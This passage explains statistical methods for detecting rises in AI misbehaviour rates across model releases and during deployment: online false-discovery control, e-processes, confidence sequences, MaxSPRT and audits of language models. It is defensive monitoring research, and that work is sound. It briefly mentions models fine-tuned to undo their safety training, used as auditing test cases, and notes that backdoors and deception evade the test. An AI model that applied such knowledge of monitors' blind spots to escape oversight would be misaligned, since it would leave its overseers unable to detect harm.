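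Foster and Stine's alpha-investing (2008) lets discoveries pay for later tests. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, describe it as a wealth W that changes with each result:

1. Start with some wealth, such as W = 0.05.
2. Stake an amount φ_t no larger than the current wealth. The threshold is α_t = φ_t/(1 + φ_t).
3. After a discovery, take back the stake and add α. Otherwise, lose the stake.

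With α at 10%, staking 0.02 from a wealth of 0.05 gives the test a p-value threshold of 0.0196. The wealth falls to 0.03 if the test yields no discovery and rises to 0.15 if it does. A discovery can add wealth because it lengthens the list of discoveries, which can then include more expected false positives at the same false proportion. Alpha-investing controls the marginal FDR, a variant of the FDR equal to the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries.

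LORD spreads each reward over later tests by the same shares γ. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it to LORD++:

α_t = W₀γ_t + (α − W₀)γ_(t−τ₁) + α[γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …]

Here W₀ is the starting wealth and τ₁, τ₂, … are the times of past discoveries. The first discovery adds only α − W₀ to the wealth because the FDR's denominator is the larger of 1 and the number of discoveries, so it stays at 1 until the second discovery. The rule keeps the sum of all thresholds so far, divided by that denominator, at or below α.

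LORD++ deducts from the error budget for every test, including tests of real changes, which cannot produce false positives. *SAFFRON* (2018) instead estimates how much of the budget has been used on true null hypotheses. It deducts only for tests with p-values above a cutoff λ, usually 0.5, and multiplies each deduction by 1/(1 − λ). Its thresholds start lower than those of LORD++ but fall only after a p-value above λ.

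Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, replace p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Their method, e-LOND, declares a change when the e-value E_t is at least 1/α_t, where

α_t = αγ_t(R_(t−1) + 1)

and R_(t−1) is the number of earlier discoveries. The proof is short. A declared change has α_tE_t ≥ 1, and from then on the list contains at least R_(t−1) + 1 changes. A false discovery therefore adds at most α_tE_t/(R_(t−1) + 1) = αγ_tE_t to the false share, at that time and at every later one. These bounds average at most αγ_t each, and the γ's add up to at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. Nothing in the argument depends on how the tests are related. Since the bound holds at all later times at once, it covers SupFDR too.

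### Twelve releases with two discoveries

Suppose a developer tests one primary category at each release, with α = 10%, W₀ = 5% and shares γ_t = 1/[t(t + 1)], which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The p-values are invented. LORD++ and SAFFRON flag changes at releases 2 and 3 only. The last column assumes that e-LOND makes the same two discoveries.

| Release | p-value | Alpha-spending threshold | LORD++ threshold | SAFFRON threshold | e-value needed for e-LOND |
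|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 1.7% | 0.83% | 1.25% | 60 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.83% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 60 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.50% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 67 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.33% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 100 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.24% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 140 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.18% | 0.76% | 0.83% | 187 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.14% | 0.52% | 0.83% | 240 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.11% | 0.38% | 0.50% | 300 |
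| 10 | 0.92 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 0.50% | 367 |
| 11 | 0.38 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.33% | 440 |
| 12 | not yet known | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.33% | 520 |

Alpha-spending does not detect the change at release 3, but LORD++ does, and its next threshold is 6.1%, looser than the usual 5%. After eight releases without another discovery, the threshold falls to 0.19%. At that level, detecting a doubling with 80% power requires about 45 events in the baseline sample instead of 23. A discovery at release 12 would raise the next threshold to 5.2%.

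These shares assign half the budget to the first test. The default shares of Ramdas and colleagues suit streams of thousands of tests and would have set the first two LORD++ thresholds here at 0.25% and 0.05%.

Rare behaviours reduce SAFFRON's advantage, because exact tests on small counts often give p-values close to 1, and each of these uses up some of SAFFRON's error budget. Robertson and colleagues describe ADDIS, a variant that ignores very large p-values, and mention versions of LORD++ and SAFFRON for counts.

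Converting a p-value into an e-value loses a lot of statistical power. One valid conversion, 1/(2√p), turns release 2's p-value of 0.004 into an e-value of about 8, but e-LOND requires 60. Reaching 60 would take a p-value of 0.00007. A developer who wants to use e-LOND should therefore compute e-values directly from the counts.

STAMPEDE, a clinical trial that compared prostate cancer treatments with a shared control group, shows how these methods perform with few tests. Robertson and colleagues applied several methods to its first seven p-values, allowing for 20 tests in all. Uncorrected tests at 5% found three effective treatments, SAFFRON and BH found two, alpha-spending found one and LORD++ found none. The threshold for the eighth treatment would have been 1.65% under SAFFRON and 0.02% under LORD++. On 172,328 p-values from a mouse genetics database, by contrast, LORD++ made 8,517 discoveries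 and alpha-spending made 795. Robertson and colleagues conclude that online methods work best with more than 1,000 tests. A developer testing 20 categories at each release would need 50 releases to reach 1,000.

### Successive comparisons share data

The methods rely on different assumptions about how the tests are related. "Valid given the past" means that, whatever the earlier decisions were, a test keeps its stated error rate or an e-value still averages at most 1.

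| Method | Dependence allowed | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Any | Family-wise error rate |
| Alpha-investing | Valid given the past | Marginal FDR |
| LORD++, SAFFRON | Independent | FDR |
| LORD++, SAFFRON | Valid given the past | Marginal FDR |
| LOND (e-LOND's thresholds, with p-values) | Independent or positive | FDR |
| r-LOND (LOND's thresholds divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t) | Any | FDR |
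| e-LOND | Any | FDR and SupFDR |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | Valid given the past | FDR |

When each release is compared with the one before, the tests are usually neither independent nor valid given past results. Neighbouring comparisons share a release, and if its count is high by chance, the first comparison is pushed towards a rise and the next towards a fall. With equal samples and counts large enough for a normal approximation, a false rise at the 5% level gives the next comparison about an 18% chance of also being a false positive.

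This dependence is negative, with a correlation of about −0.5 between neighbouring release comparisons. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) proves FDR control only for positive dependence between nearby tests. Robertson and colleagues describe versions of LORD++ and SAFFRON that control the marginal FDR under any dependence between nearby tests, though often with stricter thresholds. In their simulations of the ordinary versions, with correlations of plus or minus 0.5 between test statistics, LORD++ controlled the FDR, but SAFFRON exceeded its target when real changes were few and the tests were two-sided.

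A developer can remove the dependence by grading a fresh sample of the old release's traffic for every comparison, which roughly doubles the grading. Otherwise it can use the versions built for dependence between nearby tests, or e-LOND, which controls the FDR itself under any dependence but has less power. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, criticise e-LOND for taking its thresholds from a schedule fixed in advance. Their e-LORD uses a share of the remaining budget and can adjust that share after each result, but it needs e-values that are valid given the past. Xu and colleagues' "closed" version improves on e-LOND and remains valid under any dependence. In the twelve-release example, if the first release had produced an e-value of exactly 20, the second would need 30 under e-LOND but only 10 under the closed version.

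With 20 categories at each release, the tests come in batches. Zrnic and colleagues designed BatchBH for this case. It runs BH at each release, at a level that depends on earlier discoveries, and controls the FDR both per release and overall. BatchBH requires independent p-values. A second version allows positive dependence within a batch but not between batches, so it also needs fresh baseline samples for each release.

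For final claims, a simpler rule is probably better. A developer that expects five releases a year can give each release an error budget of 1% and use Holm's method within that release. The chance of making any false claim in a year is then at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. The budget resets every January, so the developer must state that the guarantee covers only one year.

### Letting old tests fade

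Ramdas and colleagues name two problems with methods that give old results the same weight as recent ones. In "alpha-death", a long run without discoveries uses up nearly all the wealth, and only an extremely strong result can replenish it. In "piggybacking", many early discoveries build up so much wealth that later thresholds become lax, which leads to a burst of false positives in a quiet period. The overall FDR stays under control despite the burst because the old discoveries still count.

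Their remedy is to discount the past. If a discovery's weight falls by a factor δ with each later test, the decaying-memory FDR is the expected value of

(weighted number of false discoveries) / (weighted number of all discoveries)

With one test per release and δ = 0.8, a discovery from ten releases ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one. A developer that controls this rate can claim that its recent announcements are mostly right, but not that its whole record is.

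Fading old rewards prevents piggybacking but does not restore a used-up error budget. To restore it, Ramdas and colleagues let the method stop testing until the weight on past tests has faded enough to start again. During such a pause, a release tracker could publish its raw counts and make no formal claims. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) instead changes the LORD rule to prevent alpha-death, and controls a smoothed form of the decaying rate. Zhang and colleagues offer fading versions of e-LORD and e-SAFFRON.

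### Choosing the baseline

Comparing a new release with the previous one shows what the latest changes did. Comparing it with a fixed reference, such as GPT-5, shows whether the product has become safer since that release, and comparing it with the best earlier model shows whether it is the best so far.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss a gradual rise in misbehaviour. If a behaviour becomes 10% more common at each of ten releases, it ends up 2.6 times as common as at the start. With samples of equal size, 100 expected events in the first sample and a significance threshold of 0.25%, each comparison with the previous release has only a 1% to 3% chance of detecting the rise. Comparing the last release with the first would almost certainly detect it.

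OpenAI's rates for violence show a milder version of the same pattern. They went from 7.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 13.7 for GPT-5.4. None of the three successive comparisons has a p-value below 0.25, but comparing GPT-5 directly with GPT-5.4 gives 0.03. This example uses violence because its rate rose at every step, and the 0.03 would not remain significant after correcting for the nine categories that have four rates.

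A fixed reference also makes the tests dependent, because every later comparison uses the same old count. If that count was low by chance, all later releases look worse than they should. For one-sided tests this dependence is usually positive, and LOND remains valid under positive dependence, but a low reference count can still produce a cluster of false regressions. The reference should therefore have a larger sample than any single release.

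### When the baseline won partly by luck

A developer that compares each new model with the best earlier one is using a baseline chosen for its low count, and low counts are partly luck. Suppose eight earlier releases all had the same true rate, with 10 expected events each. The lowest of the eight counts will average about 5.8, so a ninth release with the same rate, averaging 10, will look about 70% worse. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any baseline chosen for an extreme score. Comparing with the worst earlier model would make the ninth release look better.

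Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer that scores several candidate models on one set of questions, keeps the winner, trains an update of it and tests whether the update is more accurate. Luck has inflated the winner's old scores, so the usual advice is to discard them. Chen and Li instead reuse them, because an inflated baseline makes the update look worse and so cannot, on average, cause a false claim of improvement. Reuse also saves money, since each old question needs only an answer from the new model. With 256 new answers, a developer gets 256 pairs by reusing old scores and 128 by testing both models on fresh questions.

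Chen and Li prove that a one-sided exact McNemar test on the reused and fresh pairs together keeps the false-upgrade rate at or below 5% for whichever model won, even if the candidates tend to fail on the same questions. This needs a separate proof because an average bias in the safe direction does not by itself limit the chance of a false upgrade. The guarantee requires that the questions are independent draws, the winner is the top scorer, and the developer fixes the recipe for each possible update before seeing the scores.

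The method was tested on updates of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, some of which made the model worse. In a study of 64 groups of models, following the method's decisions gave accuracy 1.9 percentage points higher than always updating and 4.5 points higher than never updating. In another study, of 48 groups, the gains were 16.8 and 5.4 points. Neither study showed that the method beat a fresh test with the same budget.

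This protection does not extend to alarms that a new model is worse than the best earlier one. Those alarms become more likely to be false, so the developer should base them on a newly graded sample from the winning baseline. The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, where errors are common. Luck makes up a much larger part of a winning score when a sample contains only ten flagged responses.

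### Testing the trend directly

A claim that a behaviour has become steadily more common concerns all the releases, and one test can use them all. This also avoids the problem of overlapping comparisons, because each sample enters once. Poisson regression models the expected count μ_i for release i as

log μ_i = log N_i + a + b·s_i

where N_i is the number of graded turns and s_i is the release's position, here 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rate changes by a factor of e^b per release, and the null hypothesis is b = 0. The plan should say whether s_i means the release number or its date, since the gaps between releases differ.

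The rate for violence is estimated to rise 18% per release, with a 95% interval of 1% to 37% and a p-value of 0.03. An ordered contrast gives a similar estimate. It multiplies the logarithms of the four rates by −3, −1, 1 and 3, adds the results and divides by the standard error of the sum. This method counts every release equally, whereas the regression gives more weight to larger samples.

Both calculations assume that sampling is the only source of noise around the trend line. That assumption fails badly for the hate category, where the rates were 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0. Poisson regression gives a rise of 29% per release with a p-value below one in a million, although the rate more than halved between the second release and the third. The variance of the counts around the fitted line is about 17 times what the Poisson model allows. Estimating the extra variation from the data and accounting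 for the small number of releases, only four, raises the p-value to 0.34.

A developer with four releases can say that the first and last differ, but has little basis for calling the difference a trend. If releases differ for reasons unrelated to time, all 24 orders of the four rates are equally likely. The chance that the rate rises at every release is therefore 1/24, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 8%. Grading more outputs from each release does not lower this minimum. With five releases it falls to 1.7%, and with six to 0.3%. Repeating the trend test at each new release also uses up part of the error budget.

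### Deciding on one update, and ranking many models

Testing by betting can reduce the labelling that one update needs. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) classifies an update as improved, worsened or negligible within a tolerance chosen beforehand. A judge model predicts the result for every prompt, and people label prompts one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Four one-sided tests share the labels. Each test starts with a wealth of 1, bets against its null hypothesis and rejects it when the wealth reaches 2/α, or 40 at the 5% level. A wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true null hypotheses, so its probability is at most α whenever labelling stops.

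The method, called SOLD, also selects prompts for people to label. The usual approach favours prompts where the judge has low confidence. But if the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new model is right and is wrong, that one label moves the estimate a long way, and the test has to keep all its bets small in case this happens. SOLD therefore selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the prediction. It needed fewer labels than every competing method in simulations and on two question-answering datasets. The usual approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

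For a behaviour seen once in 20,000 responses, the savings would probably be smaller. Almost every prompt looks clean to the judge but could still involve a failure, so the rule would spread labels over nearly all of them. SOLD also limits the error for only one update at a time. A developer that uses it at every release still needs to control error across the series, and could do so by passing the wealth from each update, which is an e-value, to e-LOND.

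Leaderboards repeat comparisons between many models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models repeatedly on four benchmarks in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over 20 runs. All the reversals involved three closely matched models.

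The BB-EDGE method keeps a running e-value for each claim that one model outperforms another, so ten models give 90 claims. It controls the chance of ever publishing a false claim, over all pairs and all runs. At the 5% level, a claim tested alone would need an e-value of 20. With 90 claims, each needs 20 plus the total shortfall of the other claims still below 20. If the other 89 all have an e-value of 1, each falls short by 19, so the first needs 1,711. As more claims pass 20, they drop out of the sum and the threshold falls. After two runs of GSM8K, BB-EDGE had settled 41 of the 45 pairs, using 67% fewer runs than the best alternative.

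The resulting ranking applies to those benchmark questions under that testing procedure, and Gao and colleagues make no claim about unseen questions. They also fix the list of comparisons before the runs begin, so a leaderboard that adds models every month would have to reserve part of its error budget for future models.

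## Monitoring one behaviour continuously after release

The tests so far use one count per release, from a sample whose size was set in advance. A deployed model produces new responses all the time, so a developer can detect a regression sooner by checking the count every day instead of waiting for the full sample. But an ordinary 5% test is valid for only one check.

### What repeated looks cost

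In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how likely an analyst is to get a false positive when testing the accumulated data at evenly spaced times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, reports their results for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the figures for 10 to 100 looks, for normally distributed measurements and for results with only two possible outcomes.

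| Looks | False alarms, normal data | False alarms, two-outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% | – |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | – |

The last column is closer to the situation with rare misbehaviour. If two releases with the same rate share the traffic equally, testing after every flagged response is like testing after every coin toss. Early looks add little risk of a false alarm, because a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05 until there are six events, all from one release, but the risk grows with later looks. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) simulated the same design, and 26% of runs had raised a false alarm by the 150th toss. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

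Methods designed for repeated looks at the data limit the false positives that those looks cause. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 100 looks comparing two groups that had no true difference. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, while a procedure based on e-values gave them in 2.2%.

### A fair bet on every response

An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor. Suppose the plan allows a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, and the developer wants to know if the rate has doubled to 20. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each graded response at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 10 per 100,000.

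Write p₀ = 0.0001 for the tolerated rate and p₁ = 0.0002 for the doubled one. A flagged response multiplies the wealth by p₁/p₀, which is 2. A clean response multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is about 0.9999. If the true rate is p₀, the expected multiplier is

p₀ × p₁/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1

If the true rate is below p₀, the expected multiplier is below 1. The bettor therefore cannot expect to gain while the behaviour stays within the tolerated rate. After n turns with k flagged responses, the wealth is approximately

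E = 2^k × e^(−n/10,000)

Each event doubles the wealth, and each 100,000 turns multiplies it by e^−10, or about 0.000045. Starting from 1, the wealth after 100,000 turns is about 0.05 if there are ten events, the number expected at the tolerated rate, and about 48 if there are twenty.

### Ville's inequality

The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The argument has four steps:

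1. Choose any number of turns n. Let the bettor stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or at turn n if it never does.
2. Whatever has happened so far, the next bet has an expected multiplier of at most 1, and stopping leaves the wealth as it is. The expected wealth at the stopping time is therefore at most 1.
3. The wealth is at least 1/α in every run that reaches the threshold, and it is never negative in the others. The expected wealth is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the threshold.
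4. Combining the two bounds, the probability of reaching 1/α within n turns is at most α. Since this is true for every n, it is also true for monitoring that never ends.

The error guarantee is the same whether a developer checks every hour or only after a worrying news story, because the proof does not depend on how often or why anyone checks.

The second step requires the tolerated rate to hold for each response given the earlier ones. A user who keeps repeating a request that produced a flagged response breaks this condition, and five in a row would multiply the wealth by 32. Counting only one event per person, a rule used in drug safety, prevents this.

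### How many events raise an alarm

For this bet, the wealth reaches 20 when k is at least (n/10,000 + 3.0)/0.693. The next table compares that threshold with the one for an ordinary one-sided 5% test that the developer runs once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

| Turns graded | Events expected at the tolerated rate | Events for an alarm, continuous monitoring | Events for an alarm, single planned test |
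|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 34 | 29 |
| 500,000 | 50 | 77 | 63 |

After 200,000 turns, a test that can be checked at any time needs five more events to raise an alarm than a single planned test does, but it lets the developer act early. If the rate has been double the baseline from the start, 10,000 turns contain two events on average, and the logarithm of the wealth grows by 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes 78,000 turns at that pace. The actual average is about 84,000 because the last event usually carries the wealth past 20. A single planned test on 100,000 turns would detect the doubling 84% of the time.

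The same overshoot lowers the chance of a false alarm over unlimited monitoring from 5% to about 4% when the behaviour occurs at exactly the tolerated rate.

The tolerated rate has to be a firm number. If a developer sets it at 10 per 100,000 because the previous release had 20 events in 200,000 turns, the true old rate could be anything from about 6 to 15 per 100,000. At a true rate of 15, this bet would eventually raise an alarm about a model that had not changed. The developer can avoid this by choosing the tolerated rate on grounds of harm, or by keeping part of the traffic on the old release and betting on which release produced each flagged response. With equal, randomly assigned traffic, a bet on a doubling multiplies the wealth by 4/3 for an event from the new release and by 2/3 for an event from the old one. If the two releases have equal rates, these multipliers average 1, however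 common the behaviour is. Detecting a true doubling this way takes about 55 events in total, compared with about 17 when the tolerated rate is known.

### When the size of the change is unknown

A bet on a rate of 20 works best when the true rate is 20. Its wealth typically grows in the long run only if the true rate is above 14.4 per 100,000, so a rise from 10 to 13 could go undetected forever. If the true rate is 15, the bet on 20 takes around 800,000 turns on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 290,000 for a bet on 15. If the true rate is 40, it takes around 19,000 turns, compared with about 14,000 for a bet on 40.

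The developer can divide the stake among several bets. If each has an expected multiplier of at most 1, so does their total, and Ville's inequality applies to the sum. With a third of the stake on each of 15, 20 and 40, the wealth is

E = ⅓ [1.5^k e^(−n/20,000) + 2^k e^(−n/10,000) + 4^k e^(−3n/10,000)]

The total is always at least a third of what the best single bet would have earned. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after at most about 112,000 turns on average instead of 84,000, but the developer no longer needs to have guessed the size of the change correctly.

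Another approach is to estimate the rate from earlier responses and use that estimate as the next bet. The guarantee holds as long as each bet uses only data that came before it, so it is lost if someone looks at a week's results and then decides what the developer would have bet at the start of that week.

### A confidence sequence

An alarm shows only that the rate is above the tolerated one. To find out which rates remain plausible, the developer can run a separate bettor against every possible rate. At any moment, the rates whose bettors have wealth below 20 form a confidence interval for the true rate. By Ville's inequality, the bettor against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true rate stays inside every interval in the series with at least 95% probability. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for a single sample size.

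The calculation is short if each bettor spreads the stake over all alternative rates, with weights that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 per 100,000. Let m be the number of graded turns divided by 10,000, and let u be the candidate rate divided by 10 per 100,000. With k flagged responses, the wealth of the bettor against that candidate is

E(u) = k! e^(um) / [u^k (1 + m)^(k+1)]

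The interval contains every u for which this is below 20. For samples in which the observed rate is exactly 20 per 100,000, the results are:

| Turns graded | Events | 95% confidence sequence | Ordinary exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 | 6.5 to 45.5 | 9.6 to 36.8 |
| 200,000 | 40 | 11.4 to 32.0 | 14.3 to 27.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 15.5 to 25.3 | 17.3 to 23.0 |

The intervals are 40% to 70% wider than ordinary ones. A public dashboard of misbehaviour rates should still use them, because visitors can return as often as they like and quote the most striking day. Ordinary intervals would each be valid on their own, but the one someone chose to quote would have more than a 5% chance of missing the true rate.

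The betting method can also support a claim that the rate is low. To show that it is below 10 per 100,000, one could bet on a rate of 5 per 100,000, so that each event halves the wealth and each 10,000 clean turns multiply it by e^0.5. With no events, the wealth reaches 20 after 60,000 turns. A bet on zero reaches 20 after 30,000 clean turns, the same number the rule of three gives, but a single event reduces its wealth to zero. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, the bet on 5 takes 195,000 turns on average to reach 20. The conclusion applies to the future only if the rate stays the same.

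### Fixed schedules and vaccine surveillance

Researchers running clinical trials dealt with repeated looks long before e-processes existed. In a group-sequential design, they choose a small number of looks and set the p-value threshold at each one below 5%, so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. The Pocock method uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.94% for two looks and 2.21% for three. McPherson found that ten looks require a threshold of 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The O'Brien–Fleming method is much stricter at first and leaves most of the allowed error for the last look. With three looks, its thresholds are about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%.

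These thresholds assume normally distributed data, so rare counts need exact calculations. Suppose the developer plans to look after 100,000 turns and again after 200,000. If the rate is 10 per 100,000, the chance of 19 or more events at the first look is 0.7%, and the chance of 29 or more at the second is 3.4%. Their sum is below 5%, so the developer can use both thresholds. A single test at 200,000 turns would also need 29 events, so adding the first look doesn't raise the final threshold. Because counts are whole numbers, the single test's error probability would be 3.4% rather than the full 5%, which leaves room for the 0.7% from the first look.

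Alpha spending makes the schedule more flexible. The previous section applied it to successive releases, and here it applies to successive looks at one hypothesis. The analyst decides in advance how much of the 5% to use by each stage of data collection, then computes each threshold at the time of the look. The number and timing of the looks can change, but *Sequential Analysis* warns that the decision to look must not depend on the data. A developer who schedules an extra look because the count seems high breaks this rule.

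Vaccine surveillance uses a method closer to continuous monitoring. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which analyses health records every week, adopted the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works. Suppose there have been c events, where a known baseline rate predicts μ. The log-likelihood ratio compares the best-fitting rate with the baseline:

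LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

When c is not above μ, the analyst sets the ratio to zero. The analyst raises an alarm if the ratio reaches a critical value, and stops without one if μ reaches a limit T first. Because the ratio uses the rate that best fits the data already seen, it is not a fair bet and Ville's inequality does not apply. The analyst instead calculates the critical value exactly for the chosen T. It is 3.63 for T = 20 and 4.32 for T = 1,000, so a much longer surveillance period raises the critical value only a little.

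At a rate of 10 events per 100,000 turns, T = 20 corresponds to 200,000 turns. MaxSPRT then requires 20 events by 100,000 turns to signal, and 34 by 200,000. The table compares three ways to monitor for a doubling of the rate.

| Method | What the plan fixes | Chance of an alarm within 200,000 turns if the rate doubles | Average turns to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planned looks | Dates of the looks | 97% | 140,000 |
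| MaxSPRT | Baseline and maximum length | 92% | 70,000 |
| E-process betting on 20 | Tolerated rate and the bet | About 93% | 84,000 |

Monitoring with the e-process has no end, so its average includes alarms after 200,000 turns, while the averages for MaxSPRT and two planned looks include only alarms before then. Allowing for this difference, MaxSPRT and the e-process are about equally fast, and both are much faster than two planned looks.

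Kulldorff and Silva explain that speed matters more once a product is on the market than it does in a trial. Recruiting patients for a trial is expensive, so researchers want a small final sample, and a slight delay in finding a harm affects only the participants. People outside the study already use a product on the market, so a delay affects them too, and extending the surveillance is cheap. The same is true of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

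In the basic form of MaxSPRT, a single flagged response in the first 98 turns of the example would raise an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva also found that requiring at least three events before any alarm lowers the critical value from 3.63 to 3.29. This raises the power to detect a doubling from 92.1% to 93.6%, and alarms come slightly sooner on average. They recommend a minimum of three to six events. Monitoring still has to begin with the first users, because those events could all occur early.

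MaxSPRT has done well in at least one test on known harms, a study of about eight million insured Americans over six years described in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. It found four of five known drug risks and raised no alarm for two drugs used as negative controls. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following any alarm with a large cohort study, because rapid surveillance can adjust for few other differences between the groups it compares.

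A developer who publishes safety reports one and two months after each release can use planned looks, which have the most power at the end. MaxSPRT works well when the baseline is well measured and monitoring has a definite end date, such as the planned arrival of the next model. An e-process is better if nobody knows how long the deployment will last, or if staff will look at the data whenever something worries them. Software companies face a similar choice when they release a new version to a small random group of devices first. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, argued in 2026 that anytime-valid tests are better than group-sequential tests for these releases, because data arrive continuously and every minute of delay harms users. Lindon says such tests can also monitor scores from AI graders.

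### Applications to AI models

Three recent studies apply e-processes to AI systems. The events they track are all far more common than one in 10,000, so the studies are better evidence that the method works than of how quickly it would detect rare misbehaviour.

The closest to release tracking is Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They wanted a regulator or developer to be able to check, through ordinary access to a model, that it still behaves like an approved version. The auditor sends each prompt to both models, and a scoring function rates the two responses from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, converts a score b into a number φ(b) between −½ and ½. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by

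[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b is the approved model's score and b′ is the current model's. With ε = 0, the test looks for any change in the distribution of scores. If there is none, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair. A larger ε tolerates a larger change.

They fine-tuned three open models to undo their safety training, saved ten versions of each along the way, and tested the versions for toxic language. The test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. When nothing had changed, fewer than 5% of runs raised an alarm after 4,000 prompts. In a second experiment, they compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, using a tolerance equal to the effect of adding examples to the prompt. The test detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

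Toxicity scores differ from one response to the next, so almost every prompt carries some information. With a rare behaviour and a yes-or-no label, nearly every pair is a tie that leaves the wealth unchanged. No prompt can more than double the wealth, so an alarm needs at least five flagged responses. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, five take 25,000 prompts on average. A grader that gives scores instead of labels could speed this up, but only if changes in the many low scores accompany changes in the few serious cases. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only with particular inputs, and that some behaviours, including deception, still lack a good scoring function.

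*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) monitors a deployed system against a tolerated risk ε. Each response has a loss z between 0 and 1 and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where the bet size λ can depend on earlier losses. If z is 1 for a flagged response and 0 for a clean one, and ε is 10 per 100,000, the earlier bet on a doubling is this formula with λ very close to 1. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, has never exceeded ε. The data can otherwise change in any way, and the responses need not be independent.

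They tested the method on image classifiers and on a model of wear in a ship's turbine, with ε at 10% and a false-alarm limit of 10%. In one experiment, the share of unfamiliar images in the stream grew by five percentage points every 200 steps. A simple running average of the loss reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. The betting method kept false alarms within the limit and had the shortest delays of the methods that guarantee such a limit. They ran a separate test for each possible setting of the system, and the 10% limit applies to each setting separately, so an operator who switches between settings based on the results would need a further correction.

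*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives a framework for audits in which a person or program searches for weaknesses, choosing each test case after seeing the earlier results. Because the auditor deliberately picks difficult cases, the results can't be used to estimate an average rate. The framework instead tests two hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the system meets a target in every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. An e-process against this null can show that the system has a weakness. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy finds a failing subgroup within a set budget of cases and then keeps sampling from failing subgroups. An e-process against this null can show that the system has passed this particular audit.

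One experiment gave a simulated system an artificial weakness in chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it existed with 15 to 25 labelled answers. Without that knowledge, the best methods learned where to sample and beat fixed sampling plans by a wide margin. The other experiment used a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

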